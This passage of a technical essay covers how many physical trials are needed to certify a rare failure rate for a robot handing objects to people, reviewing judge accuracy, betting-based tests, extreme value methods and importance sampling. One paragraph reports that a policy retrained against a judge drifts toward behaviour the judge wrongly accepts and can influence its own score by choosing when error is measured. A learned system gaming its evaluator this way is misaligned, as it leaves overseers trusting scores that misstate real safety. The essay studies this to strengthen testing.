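If the person or program judging the trials notices only a share s of the unsafe events, the rate of recorded failures is s × p, so the testers need 1/s times as many clean trials. A judge that misses half of the hard contacts doubles the requirement to about 59,900 clean trials.

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models to judge whether a robot succeeded, based on its instruction and frames from a recording. *Guardian* (2025) describes one trained to detect failures. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a world model, checks its judge against human labels on 100 real clips. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, including a set of 30 scripted kitchen episodes, all failures. The error rates below are for failed tasks, and harmful contact may be harder to detect. The last column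 applies each detection rate to the handover target.

| Judge | Failures caught | Successes called failures | Clean handovers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in *Guardian* | 76% | 9% | 39,400 |
| Judge in *OSCAR* | 90% | 34% | 33,300 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on the kitchen episodes (Navasardyan and colleagues) | 40%, and 57% in a rerun | no successes in the set | 74,900, or 52,900 at the rerun's rate |

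A judge can make such errors even when its overall agreement with people is high. The judge in *ScaleEvals* agreed with human graders on 90.7% of the milestones they checked, but the robot had missed a third of the milestones that the judge credited. Wan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the two kinds of error separately and to state what kind of recording they used to measure them.

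Even a good judge's performance depends on where the recordings come from. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on more than 50,000 episodes. On new recordings of the same robot model, it gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 99.3% of the time. On recordings from laboratories and robots it had not seen, the figure was 89.0%, slightly below the 90.0% for the model Chen started from.

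These judges are weakest on tasks that depend on contact. Navasardyan and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes recognised, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge averaged 0.77. The judges did well when an object's movement revealed the outcome, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. They also tended to label ambiguous videos as successes. Giving the best judge a close-up of the relevant region raised its average by about 0.02. A hard contact during a handover may last only a fraction of a second and be hidden behind someone's hand, so a force sensor is a more sensible way to detect it. Four of the sources in *FailBench* include force or sound recordings, but none of the 13 judges used them.

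A sensor has a detection rate too, since one in the wrist may miss a blow from the elbow. Testers can measure this rate, s, by staging hard contacts with a padded dummy hand. If the sensor registers all 30 of them, s is at least 90% at the 5% error level, but this figure applies in use only if the staged contacts resemble real ones. Missed detections and clustering both loosen the bound, and their effects multiply. With the ten sessions above and a judge that detects 76% of unsafe events, 300 clean handovers give a bound of about 5%.

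Retraining can invalidate s as well. Wan and colleagues explain that a policy trained to satisfy a judge moves towards behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts, so an error rate measured on the old policy no longer applies. They propose scoring the new policy with judges that played no part in its training. The policy may also influence its own score by determining when the error is measured. Abuelsamen describes a robot-hand test that measures the error when the controller predicts it has reached the goal and stops.

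### Leaving trials out

Discarding a failed trial has much the same effect as missing the failure. If testers find reasons to discard half of the hard contacts, perhaps because a volunteer reached "wrongly" or a sensor looked faulty, they are in effect using a judge that detects only half of them (s = 0.5).

Testers need to decide in advance how to count trials that someone cuts short. Sandhu and colleagues recorded five human interventions during one series of 530 trials. If a handover tester presses the stop button because the arm is heading for someone's face, dropping that trial discards the most informative one. Even one such case in 530 trials would be 19 times the target rate. A cautious rule is to count every intervention as an unsafe event unless a reviewer who doesn't know the running total decides otherwise.

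Restarting the count without limit is even worse than repeating a test ten times. If testers restart the count after each hard contact, a robot that fails once in 100 handovers is certain to eventually pass a test that requires 299 clean ones in a row. On average, this takes about 1,900 trials and 19 hard contacts.

This can happen in good faith. Engineers who repair the policy after each hard contact are right to restart the trial count, but even if none of the repairs works, the robot will pass after about 19 repairs.

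The remedy is to divide the error level among the attempts. If the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, the total never exceeds 5%. For the target of 1 in 100, the first attempt then needs 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505. Choosing when to stop by looking at the results can also raise the error level, unless the test allows for it. All of this works only if outsiders can see every attempt, so the testers should number the trials in advance and publish them all, including any they discarded and why.

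## Can a better statistical test get by with fewer trials?

Anytime-valid tests let testers look at the results after every trial and stop whenever they like without raising the error level. Statisticians usually build them by treating the trials as a series of bets.

### Testing by betting

Suppose the testers want to rule out a failure probability of p₀, say 1 in 1,000. They start with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each trial they choose a stake, λ, and after the trial they multiply their wealth by

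1 + λ(y − p₀),

where y is 1 if the trial contained an unsafe event and 0 if it was clean. The testers are betting on clean trials, so they make λ negative. Each clean trial then adds a little to their wealth, and each failure takes a lot away. If the failure probability really is p₀, gains and losses cancel on average and the bet is fair. If the robot is worse than that, the testers lose on average. They rule out p₀ once their wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% error level. Statisticians call the running wealth an e-process.

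The threshold of 20 comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who starts with 1, makes only fair or losing bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long he plays. Suppose he stops as soon as he has 20. His average final wealth can't exceed the 1 he started with, but it would if his chance of reaching 20 were greater than 1 in 20. Because the inequality covers the whole game, testers can look at the results after any trial and decide whether to stop. They can also change the stake between trials, as long as they set it before they see the next outcome.

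A tester can't bet more than their current wealth, so the largest allowed bet is λ = −1/(1 − p₀), which multiplies wealth by 1/(1 − p₀) after a clean trial and by zero after a failure. After n clean trials, wealth is 1/(1 − p₀)^n. It reaches 20 after exactly as many trials as the zero-failure rule requires, which is 2,995 for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for the handover target of 1 in 10,000. After 300 clean handovers, a tester betting against the handover target has a wealth of 1.03.

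Checking the results early carries no penalty here, because wealth rises steadily until the first failure and so has no chance peak at which a tester could stop. But the bet is already as large as it can be, so no choice of stakes can reduce the number of trials below the minimum that applies to every test.

With the all-in bet, a single failure leaves the testers with nothing to stake, so later clean trials can't win anything back. A tester who expects an occasional failure can stake less. If they stake half the maximum, a failure only halves their wealth, but each clean trial also adds only half as much. The table gives the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at the 5% error level. The last column assumes the failure happens before the robot has passed.

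| Test | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, chosen before the first trial | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Betting the maximum | 2,995 | cannot pass |
| Betting 90% of the maximum | 3,327 | 5,885 |
| Betting half the maximum | 5,987 | 7,374 |

In 1956, John Kelly worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a robot that fails with probability q, that stake is 1 − q/p₀ of the maximum, or 90% if q is a tenth of p₀. Testers don't know q in advance, so they have to guess, and a bad guess means they need more trials.

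Betting would have let the testers who planned 2,995 clean trials continue legitimately after a hard contact in trial 2,000. Switching to the longer fixed plan raised their error level to 7.6%. If they had bet half the maximum from the start, their wealth would have been about 1.36 after the contact, and they could have carried on until it reached 20. However, they would have needed 7,374 trials in total, compared with 4,742 for testers who had allowed for one failure from the beginning.

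Checking results early saves trials mostly on robots that fail too often. A robot that fails once in 100 handovers will typically have its first failure around trial 100, and testers who require a clean record can send it back to the engineers then.

### Letting simulators choose the stakes

Any stake is valid if the testers set it before the outcome, so they can base it on a source they don't trust. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators as that source. Simulated results determine only the size of the bet, while real outcomes determine whether it wins. Unlike methods that pair real and simulated trials, this one doesn't require testers to measure how far off the simulator is.

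The algorithm starts with a bank of simulators that each predict the average and variance of a performance score between 0 and 1. It combines these predictions, giving each simulator a weight, and then bets separately against every candidate value of the true average. It bets more when the combined prediction is far from the candidate, and less when the score varies a lot between trials. After each real trial, the algorithm updates the wealth from each series of bets and shifts weight towards the simulators that predicted the outcome well. It drops a candidate once the wealth from betting against it reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form an interval for the true average.

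A bad bank makes this interval wider but still valid. The proof of validity in Chen and Weng's *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) is short, because the expected multiplier in the game against the true average is 1 regardless of the stake. The proof assumes that the real trials are independent.

Chen and Weng tried the method on artificial data and on three robots. A Unitree G1 humanoid followed joystick commands while a motion-capture system measured the error in its speed. A wheeled robot with an arm, in a dataset from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had to line up its arm with small reflective targets while moving. A 500-gram steel ball on a pendulum hit a four-legged Unitree Go2, and the score was how far the robot had shifted or turned once it was stable again. Nobody had built matching simulators for the last two robots, so the algorithm used banks of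 synthetic probability distributions instead. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator with different settings for properties such as joint damping did about as well as far larger synthetic banks.

Across these experiments, the intervals were 51.6% ± 16% narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32.26% ± 8% with at most 30 real samples, and 10% ± 3% with at most 10. The weakest bank, which was biased, narrowed the intervals by 22.9% on average, but the spread was ± 60%, so it presumably made some of them wider. A reduction of about a third is useful to someone estimating a robot's average tracking error from 30 trials.

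None of this carries over to rare failures. A tracking error varies from trial to trial, and an ordinary betting test uses its first trials to estimate how much. Simulators help by providing a sensible stake from the start. In a clean run of handovers, every outcome is zero and the best stake is the maximum, which the testers know without a simulator. Even with a perfect simulator, they would still need 29,956 clean trials. Chen and Weng's algorithm would need slightly more, because it keeps every multiplier above zero and so never stakes the maximum. If the smallest multiplier is 0.01, for example, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 3,025 clean trials instead of 2,995.

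The percentages also depend on which intervals the new ones replace. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard methods that Chen and Weng review, works for any score between 0 and 1 but gives loose bounds for rare events. After 300 handovers with no failures, it gives an upper bound of 7.8%. Halving that bound would still leave 3.9%, about four times the 0.99% that the zero-failure formula gives for the same data.

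Testers could also easily mistake the weight the algorithm gives a simulator for evidence of safety. The algorithm scores each prediction as if outcomes followed a bell curve, which rare failures don't. Suppose one simulator predicts 1 failure in 10,000 trials and another predicts 1 in 1,000. At a learning rate of 1, each clean trial multiplies the first simulator's weight relative to the second's by about 3.2, although a clean trial is only 1.0009 times as likely under the first simulator's prediction. After ten clean trials, the first simulator's relative weight would have grown about 100,000-fold. The interval stays valid because the weights affect only the stakes.

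In an earlier version of the idea, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) use the bets to weight the real outcomes when averaging them. They name failure probability as one thing a tester might estimate this way. But if all 300 outcomes are zero, any weighted average of them is also zero, and the method gives no upper bound on the failure probability.

### Early stopping when comparing two policies

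Betting and related methods save many more real trials when the question is which of two policies is better. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulation that running a standard fixed-size test after every trial produces too many false winners. In the paper's own test, STEP, researchers set a maximum number of trials. Before the experiment, a program works out whether to stop at each possible pair of success counts, spreading the accepted risk of a false winner evenly over the planned trials.

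On a real robot, STEP distinguished two checkpoints of a towel-folding policy, with success rates of 56% and 92%, after 19 to 23 trials each. Snyder and colleagues had run 50. Policies with closer success rates take more trials to tell apart. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% and 76% of the time, and 100 trials of each were too few for STEP to decide between them.

The paper reports that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods that allow early stopping. It saved about that much in a simulated cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded in 500 attempts and the other succeeded in 3% of them. STEP decided after 225 trials per policy, while the earlier methods took 329 and 417. STEP's decision still relied on seeing the rare outcome several times, since a policy with a 3% success rate will have succeeded about seven times by trial 225.

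*Beyond Binary Success* compares policies by betting on how much of the task each one completes. It multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the progress scores of the new and old policies and λ is the stake, all between 0 and 1. Partial credit speeds up the decision. For five tasks on real robots, the method needed 286 trials instead of the 500 in the fixed plan. STEP, which uses only success or failure, needed 376 on the same data. In an apple-cutting task, 29 trials per policy were enough to decide the comparison using progress scores, while 50 were not enough using success counts.

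Most of that advantage disappears when the test uses hard contacts instead of progress scores. When both policies complete a clean trial, r₁ − r₀ is zero and wealth doesn't change, so after 300 clean handovers with each policy it is still 1. A hard contact by the old policy can at most double it. The testers would therefore have to see at least five hard contacts by the old policy, and none by the new one, before wealth passed 20. If the old policy fails once in 1,000 handovers, that takes about 5,000 handovers with each. Even then, they would only have evidence that the new policy makes hard contact less often than the old one, without an upper bound on how often it does.

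Comparing average contact forces would need fewer trials but could favour the wrong policy. For example, a new policy might lower the typical peak force from 20 newtons to 15 but strike someone with 200 newtons once in 1,000 handovers. Those strikes would raise its average by less than 0.2 newtons, leaving it well below the old policy's average.

### Scoring how close each trial came to harm

Counting hard contacts throws away most of what a force sensor records. If the limit is 140 newtons, a handover that peaks at 5 newtons and one that peaks at 139 both count as clean. A graded danger score keeps the difference. For example, *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024) records how close a robot arm came to a collision in each episode, with a block placed directly in its path, partly in it or barely in it. Distance is less useful for handovers because the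 gripper has to come within a few centimetres of the person's fingers every time, so peak force is probably a better score.

Without further assumptions, a graded score doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the highest peak force in 300 handovers is 100 newtons. The testers can then state with 95% confidence that at most 0.99% of handovers exceed 100 newtons. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) gives the general rule that if the worst of N scores is still safe, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This is the same formula as for zero failures. A maximum of 100 newtons is reassuring because it supports a stronger claim than a maximum of 140 would. But to claim a rate below 0.99% at 140 newtons, the testers have to assume something about how quickly higher forces become rarer.

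Some engineers average only the most dangerous scores. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) gives bounds on such averages and uses them to judge controllers for the Robotarium, a shared robot laboratory at Georgia Tech, by their expected performance in the worst 10% of cases. For a handover robot, the worst 10% means 1,000 of every 10,000 handovers, and one injury among them would hardly change the average.

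### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory supplies the missing assumption about how high scores thin out. It rests on a theorem that resembles the better-known one about averages and the bell curve. Take the largest of many independent scores and rescale it suitably. If its distribution settles down at all as the number of scores grows, it settles into one particular family of curves. A companion result covers scores above a high threshold u. The chance that a score exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

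P(score > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where the scale σ measures how far scores typically spread beyond the threshold and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

The testers can estimate all of this from moderate forces, without seeing a hard contact. Suppose 30 of the 300 handovers exceed the threshold of 20 newtons and the scale is 24 newtons. The 140-newton limit is then five scale units above the threshold, and the estimated rate of hard contacts depends on the shape.

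| Shape ξ | How the tail behaves | Estimated rate of hard contacts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Force can never exceed 260 newtons | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0 | Each further 24 newtons is 63% less likely to be exceeded | 7 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | High forces thin out more slowly | 31 in 10,000 |

Thirty readings above the threshold are too few to distinguish these rows. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of the shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k readings. If the testers' best estimate is −0.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.22, which includes all three rows. It also includes −0.25, where the force could never exceed 116 newtons and hard contacts would be impossible. The 300 handovers are therefore consistent with both a robot that never injures anyone and one that misses its target by a factor of 31.

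More trials narrow the estimate slowly. With about 3,100 handovers, the shape would be known to within ± 0.1, but the estimated rate would still range from zero to 7 in 10,000. A much gentler robot could need fewer trials. If the scale were 12 newtons, the limit would lie ten scale units out, and any shape up to 0.1 would meet the target. If the robot's estimated shape were 0, about 2,700 handovers, less than a tenth of 29,956, would be enough to rule out shapes above 0.1 at the 5% error level. These figures are a rough guide to how many trials the assumption could save, because they treat the scale as known and the formula is only approximate.

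Road-safety researchers use this approach because near misses are far more common than crashes. One danger score is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* describes how to fit a curve to the smallest of these gaps in each block of observations and treat a value below zero as a crash. The result is a crash probability per block. Handover testers who used the highest force in each session of 30 would have only ten values to fit, and their target would become about 0.3% per session.

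According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues applied extreme value models in 2025 to sensor data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads. A follow-up added near misses with roadside structures. These studies show that the method can use data robots already collect, but they estimate how dangerous the traffic is on a road. Using the method to verify one fixed controller would need a separate check against real failures.

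In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to shorten the road tests that carmakers use to validate driver assistance. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every approach and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Handover testers who extrapolate also have to choose a danger score, such as peak force or the gripper's speed at first contact. They should choose it before they start, because different scores could give different estimates from the same trials.

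The tail assumption also doesn't cover failures that have no near misses. Suppose the handover policy grips gently in every ordinary trial but drives the arm forward at full force when the camera image freezes. The peak forces in 300 ordinary handovers vary with small differences in grip and timing, and the fitted curve extrapolates that variation. Even a perfect fit couldn't be used to estimate how often the camera freezes.

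## Does testing the most dangerous conditions reduce the number of trials?

If the camera image freezes in 1 handover in 1,000, it will probably not freeze at all during 300 ordinary trials, but testers can freeze it on purpose. If they run 29 handovers with a frozen image and see no hard contact, they can conclude, at the 5% error level, that at most 10% of freezes lead to a hard contact, and therefore that freezes cause one in at most 1 handover in 10,000. Waiting for 29 freezes to happen on their own would take about 29,000 handovers.

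Testers who draw handovers from the operating distribution need at least 29,956 clean trials, but those who choose the conditions themselves can run fewer. To do so, they need to know how often each condition occurs in use and have other evidence about the conditions they leave out, since the 29 trials give no information about handovers with a working camera.

### How the weights work

Importance sampling turns this idea into a general method. Let f(x) be the share of handovers in use that have condition x, and q(x) the share of trials in which the testers create it. After n trials, the estimated failure probability is

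p̂ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is again 1 for an unsafe event and 0 for a clean trial. The ratio f/q is the weight of the trial. Suppose 1% of handovers involve a wet mug, and the testers use one in half of their trials. A hard contact with a wet mug then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a failure, and a hard contact with anything else counts as 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. On average the estimate equals p, provided that q includes every condition in which the robot can fail.

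The variance of the estimate is (p·w̄ − p²)/n, where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that happen in ordinary use. With plain sampling, every weight is 1. If the robot makes hard contact in 1% of wet-mug handovers and in no others, it exactly meets the handover target, and w̄ is 0.02. The variance is then about 50 times smaller than with plain sampling, so reaching a standard error of 10% of p takes about 20,000 trials instead of a million. If all the hard contacts happen with dry objects, w̄ is 1.98 and the variance is nearly twice that of plain sampling.

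An ideal q would draw only conditions in which the robot fails, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every weight would then equal p, so a single trial would give the exact answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that constructing this q requires already knowing p.

A badly chosen q can be much worse than none. Suppose the robot always fails when a child reaches over the counter, which happens in 1 handover in 1,000, and the testers' q gives this condition a probability of one in a million. In nearly every test of 300 trials, no child appears and the estimate misses these failures. About once in 3,000 tests, a child does appear, the failure gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimated failure probability jumps to more than 3, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The estimates still average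 to the correct value over many tests, but this doesn't help someone who runs only one.

### Finding the dangerous conditions

Engineers can easily suspect that wet mugs are dangerous, but other dangerous conditions are combinations of several factors that nobody would think to list. Engineers therefore use programs to search for these combinations, nearly always in simulation.

Adaptive stress testing trains a program to search for likely failures in simulation. In the handover case, the program would control the simulated customer's hand at each moment and learn by trial and error to produce the most likely sequence of movements that ends in a hard contact. On its own, the method finds realistic failures but does not estimate the failure rate.

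The cross-entropy method produces a test distribution q that can also be used for estimation. The testers would simulate 1,000 handovers, keep the 100 with the highest peak forces, and shift the distribution of reaching times, grips and objects towards those 100. They would repeat this until many of the simulated forces exceeded the limit. They would then fix q, draw new handovers from it and weight the results.

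O'Kelly and colleagues used this method on self-driving software, entirely in simulation. Five other cars surrounded the tested car on a 2-kilometre stretch of Californian highway, and a model trained on public traffic recordings determined how those cars usually drive. The search learned to favour scenarios in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the traffic behind it drove 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. An event counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold.

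The gain looks smaller when the runs used in the search are counted. For the rarest events that O'Kelly and colleagues report, 100,000 targeted runs gave an estimated rate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, and 100,000 plain runs gave 20 with a standard error of 14.1. But the search for the sampling distribution q had already used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of roughly 5 per million, so it would have been more precise for a single estimate at that threshold. A later search for a camera-based driving policy took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and a good q can be reused for several thresholds. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied adaptive importance sampling to a commercial driving system, Comma AI's OpenPilot, again in simulation.

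Another approach is to split a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If 1 handover in 10 exceeds 40 newtons, 1 in 10 of those exceeds 70, 1 in 10 of those exceeds 100, and 1 in 10 of those exceeds the 140-newton limit, the rate of hard contacts is 1 in 10,000. Testers can estimate each of these fractions from a few hundred runs if they can generate new handovers that resemble the ones that reached the previous level. A simulator can do this by making small changes to stored conditions and keeping only the runs that still reach the level, but a laboratory can't produce hundreds of slight variations on one customer's fumbled grip.

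In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replace these hard thresholds with gradual ones and train a neural network to map each stage's samples onto a common bell curve, so that successive stages overlap more. One of their tests was a simulated rocket landing in gusty wind, with a true failure rate of 2.3 in 100,000. With the same number of simulator runs, plain sampling had a typical error of about 105% of the true rate, ordinary splitting 18% and the new method 10%. On a small control problem with an oddly shaped failure region, ordinary splitting had a typical error of 74%, worse than plain sampling's 49%, and the new method had an error of 31%.

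Earlier researchers had formally proved that the controller in the small control problem works whenever the car starts at rest from any position in a given range. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random initial speed, it failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. They also compared two racing policies with almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, and found that one had very bad runs about 2.6 times as often as the other.

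Each of these experiments used 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs, far fewer than the millions that plain sampling needs but still far more than a limit of 300 physical trials would allow. In a simple test problem, the adaptive methods beat plain sampling only when the failure probability was below about 1 in 1,000, because for more common failures the overhead outweighed the gain.

Surrogate models need the fewest trials. A surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the outcome of a trial from its conditions, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The testers run the next trial where the surrogate's prediction of whether the robot will fail is uncertain, add the result and refit the model. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses a simpler version of this idea for simulated robot arms. It runs 10,000 trials spread evenly over the conditions, then 10,000 more in the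 zone where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The success rate rose from 33.3% in the first stage to 63.9% in the second. Searching near the boundary between success and failure shows where failures begin, but it may well leave out the conditions in which they are most frequent.

All boundary searches work only if failure is common under some conditions. If a robot strikes 1 person in 10,000 at random, regardless of the object and the reach, there is no boundary for the search to find.

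### A search on physical robots

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) searched for failures on hardware. Their robot arm used a policy trained in simulation to push a T-shaped block to a target. They first simulated 900 starting positions at several noise levels to find the failures that the simulator could predict. They then ran 10 physical trials from starting positions that looked safe in simulation but made the block travel widely. For each of 10 further trials, they considered the positions that the current surrogate model rated safe and chose the one farthest from those already tried.

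This search looks for failures where the model predicts none, which is sensible because simulated trials can't reveal what the simulator leaves out, in this case the limits of the arm's reach. On 20 new physical trials from random starts, a surrogate trained only on simulated data predicted 11% of the failures, while one also trained on the 20 physical search trials predicted 89%. For a small race car, adding 30 physical search trials raised the share of failures predicted from 36% to 100%.

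Twenty trials can make that much difference only because the failures were common. The arm's percentages correspond to 9 failures in the 20 test trials, and the better surrogate caught 8 of them. With so few failures, the surrogate could still be missing up to 43% of them at the 5% error level. Its "safe" predictions are good enough for choosing where to test next, but they do not show that the remaining conditions cause fewer than 1 failure in 10,000.

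### Keeping some ordinary trials

A defensive mixture prevents the weights from exploding. The testers draw a share m of their trials from a distribution g that targets the suspected region, and the rest from the operating distribution:

q = (1 − m)·f + m·g.

Because q is always at least (1 − m)·f, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − m). With m = 0.9, the largest possible weight is 10, so a single surprising failure can no longer ruin the estimate.

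Even with capped weights, concentrating trials on the wrong conditions can increase the number needed. If the robot's failures lie in conditions that g never draws, only the ordinary trials can reveal them, and with m = 0.9 these are a tenth of the total. The table covers the handover robot when g consists entirely of wet-mug handovers. It gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a robot whose rate of hard contacts is at the target of 1 in 10,000, depending on where those contacts happen.

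| Share of targeted trials, m | Largest weight | Clean trials needed if only wet mugs cause hard contacts | Clean trials needed if wet mugs never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 1,889 | 35,243 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 592 | 59,914 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 331 | 299,572 |

The third column shows why targeting is attractive. But unless testers can rule out the case in the last column, their test has to allow for it, and each targeted trial then increases the total number of trials needed to support the claim. Plain sampling is the safest choice for testers who know nothing about where the robot fails.

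A mixture is more useful when some trials do fail. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give an upper bound that remains valid for weighted results:

bound = p̂ + √(2V·ln(2/α)/n) + 7W·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample and W is the largest possible weight. If g finds the failures, the weighted outcomes vary little and the middle term shrinks.

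They tested the bound on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. A set of starting speeds and distances was safe according to a simplified model, but the model assumed harder braking than the car in the test could manage, and 0.845% of the starts in the set led to a collision. A surrogate located the failures in a thin strip at the edge of the set. As n grew, the gap between the new bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the gap for Clopper and Pearson's bound shrank more like 1/√n.

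The second system was a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a height range. Its surrogate missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the samples from the targeted region. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the plain one was 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%. That is a small gain for the effort, and it is consistent with the table, which shows that testers must keep m low when the surrogate is imperfect.

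Neither result helps when no trial fails. The first two terms of the bound are then zero, and the last term alone gives 5.8% for 300 trials with m = 0.5. Multiplying the ordinary zero-failure bound by the largest weight gives a tighter bound of 2.0%, but 300 trials from the operating distribution without a failure would have given 0.99%.

### The handovers nobody suspected

Suppose the testers are certain that only wet mugs can cause hard contacts. If they run 299 trials with wet mugs and see no hard contacts, they can rule out a failure rate above 1% in those handovers. Since wet mugs account for 1% of all handovers, the overall failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. This verifies the target within the budget of 300 trials, a hundredth of the number plain sampling requires.

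If the testers aren't certain that failures occur only with wet mugs, the saving disappears, even for a target ten times looser. To show that the overall failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, they could bound the failure rate for each group of handovers separately and give each bound half of the 5% error level. After 300 clean wet-mug trials, the rate for wet mugs is at most 1.22%, which contributes at most 0.12 failures per 1,000 handovers. The other 99% of handovers may then contribute at most 0.88 per 1,000, and verifying that takes about 4,160 more clean trials. Plain sampling would have needed 2,995 trials in total.

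Part of the excess comes from splitting the error level. If the testers analyse both groups together, they have to rule out every combination of the two rates that misses the target. The hardest to rule out is a robot that never makes a hard contact with wet mugs but does with other objects. That takes 2,965 clean trials with other objects, which brings the total to 3,265, still more than the 2,995 that plain sampling needs. Plain sampling would also have run about 2,965 trials with other objects, but only about 30 with wet mugs. The testers ran 300 with wet mugs, about 270 more than the claim needed, and these extra trials can't replace any of the trials with other objects.

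Targeting therefore reduces the number of trials only if the testers have a separate reason to trust the untested conditions. A partial guarantee can be enough. If a mechanical limit on the arm ensured that dry objects cause at most 1 hard contact in 20,000 handovers, half of the handover target would be left for wet mugs, and 598 wet-mug trials without a hard contact would be enough. Simulated runs might also provide such a reason, if there were a sound way to combine them with real ones. A search in a physics simulator or video world model that finds no danger in the untested conditions is weaker support, because it doesn't give a failure rate.

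Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*), trained the cars around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), they trained the networks that choose these manoeuvres only on safety-critical data, leaving out the long stretches in which nothing happens. They report that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. A 1,000-fold gain would reduce 29,956 handovers to 30. But gains this large are possible only if nearly all failures occur in situations that testers can identify in advance. That is easier to argue for crashes with other vehicles, where the danger comes from a visible manoeuvre, than for a learned policy that may misread an ordinary mug.

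### When repeated tests disagree

The estimate from a targeted test can also vary a lot between runs. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) ran an earlier importance-sampling test by Feng's group 100 times in simulation on the same driving program and got 100 different risk estimates. The number of tests also varied between driving programs. One took up to nearly 90,000 tests and others took at most about 4,000, and nobody could have predicted the difference before starting.

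The test used a common stopping rule, which ends the trials once the confidence interval is narrow relative to the estimate. This rule is risky with weighted results, because they also look precise when a rare, heavily weighted failure has not yet occurred. The rule also lacks the guarantee of an anytime-valid test, whose error bound holds whenever the trials stop.

Capito and colleagues instead calculate the number of trials in advance. This number grows exponentially with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the operating distribution departs from the test distribution, so a more aggressive q can require a very large number of trials. To make repeated tests agree, they divide the range of possible results into intervals and report the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. In simulated push tests, all 100 repeats gave the same answer for each of three pendulum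 controllers, as did all 35 repeats for each of two controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Each pendulum test took 145,800 samples, and each walking robot test took 10,939.

The agreement requires a loss of precision. The method allows errors of up to 10 percentage points for the pendulum and 20 for the walking robot, which are 1,000 and 2,000 times the handover target. A regulator who wants two laboratories to report the same number could use the method for robots that fall over often. For rare injuries, the intervals would have to be so narrow that the number of trials would again be impractical.

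### Dangerous tests on a physical robot

Most of these results come from simulation. The main exceptions are the work of Parashar and colleagues and a field test by Feng and colleagues, in which a physical car drove on highway and urban test tracks while augmented reality supplied the traffic. Testers can stage a dangerous manoeuvre this way as often as they like, without the car hitting anything if it reacts badly. The method suits cars because the test only has to show whether a collision would have happened. It doesn't suit handovers, where testers have to measure the force of contact and can't do so with a virtual hand.

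To use importance sampling on a real arm, testers must create each condition with a known probability. They can wet a mug, dim the lights or freeze the camera image at will, but they can't make a customer flinch. A volunteer told to reach early plans the movement, and it may differ from a surprised grab in speed and direction. If the testers wait for a real flinch, they are again sampling from the operating distribution.

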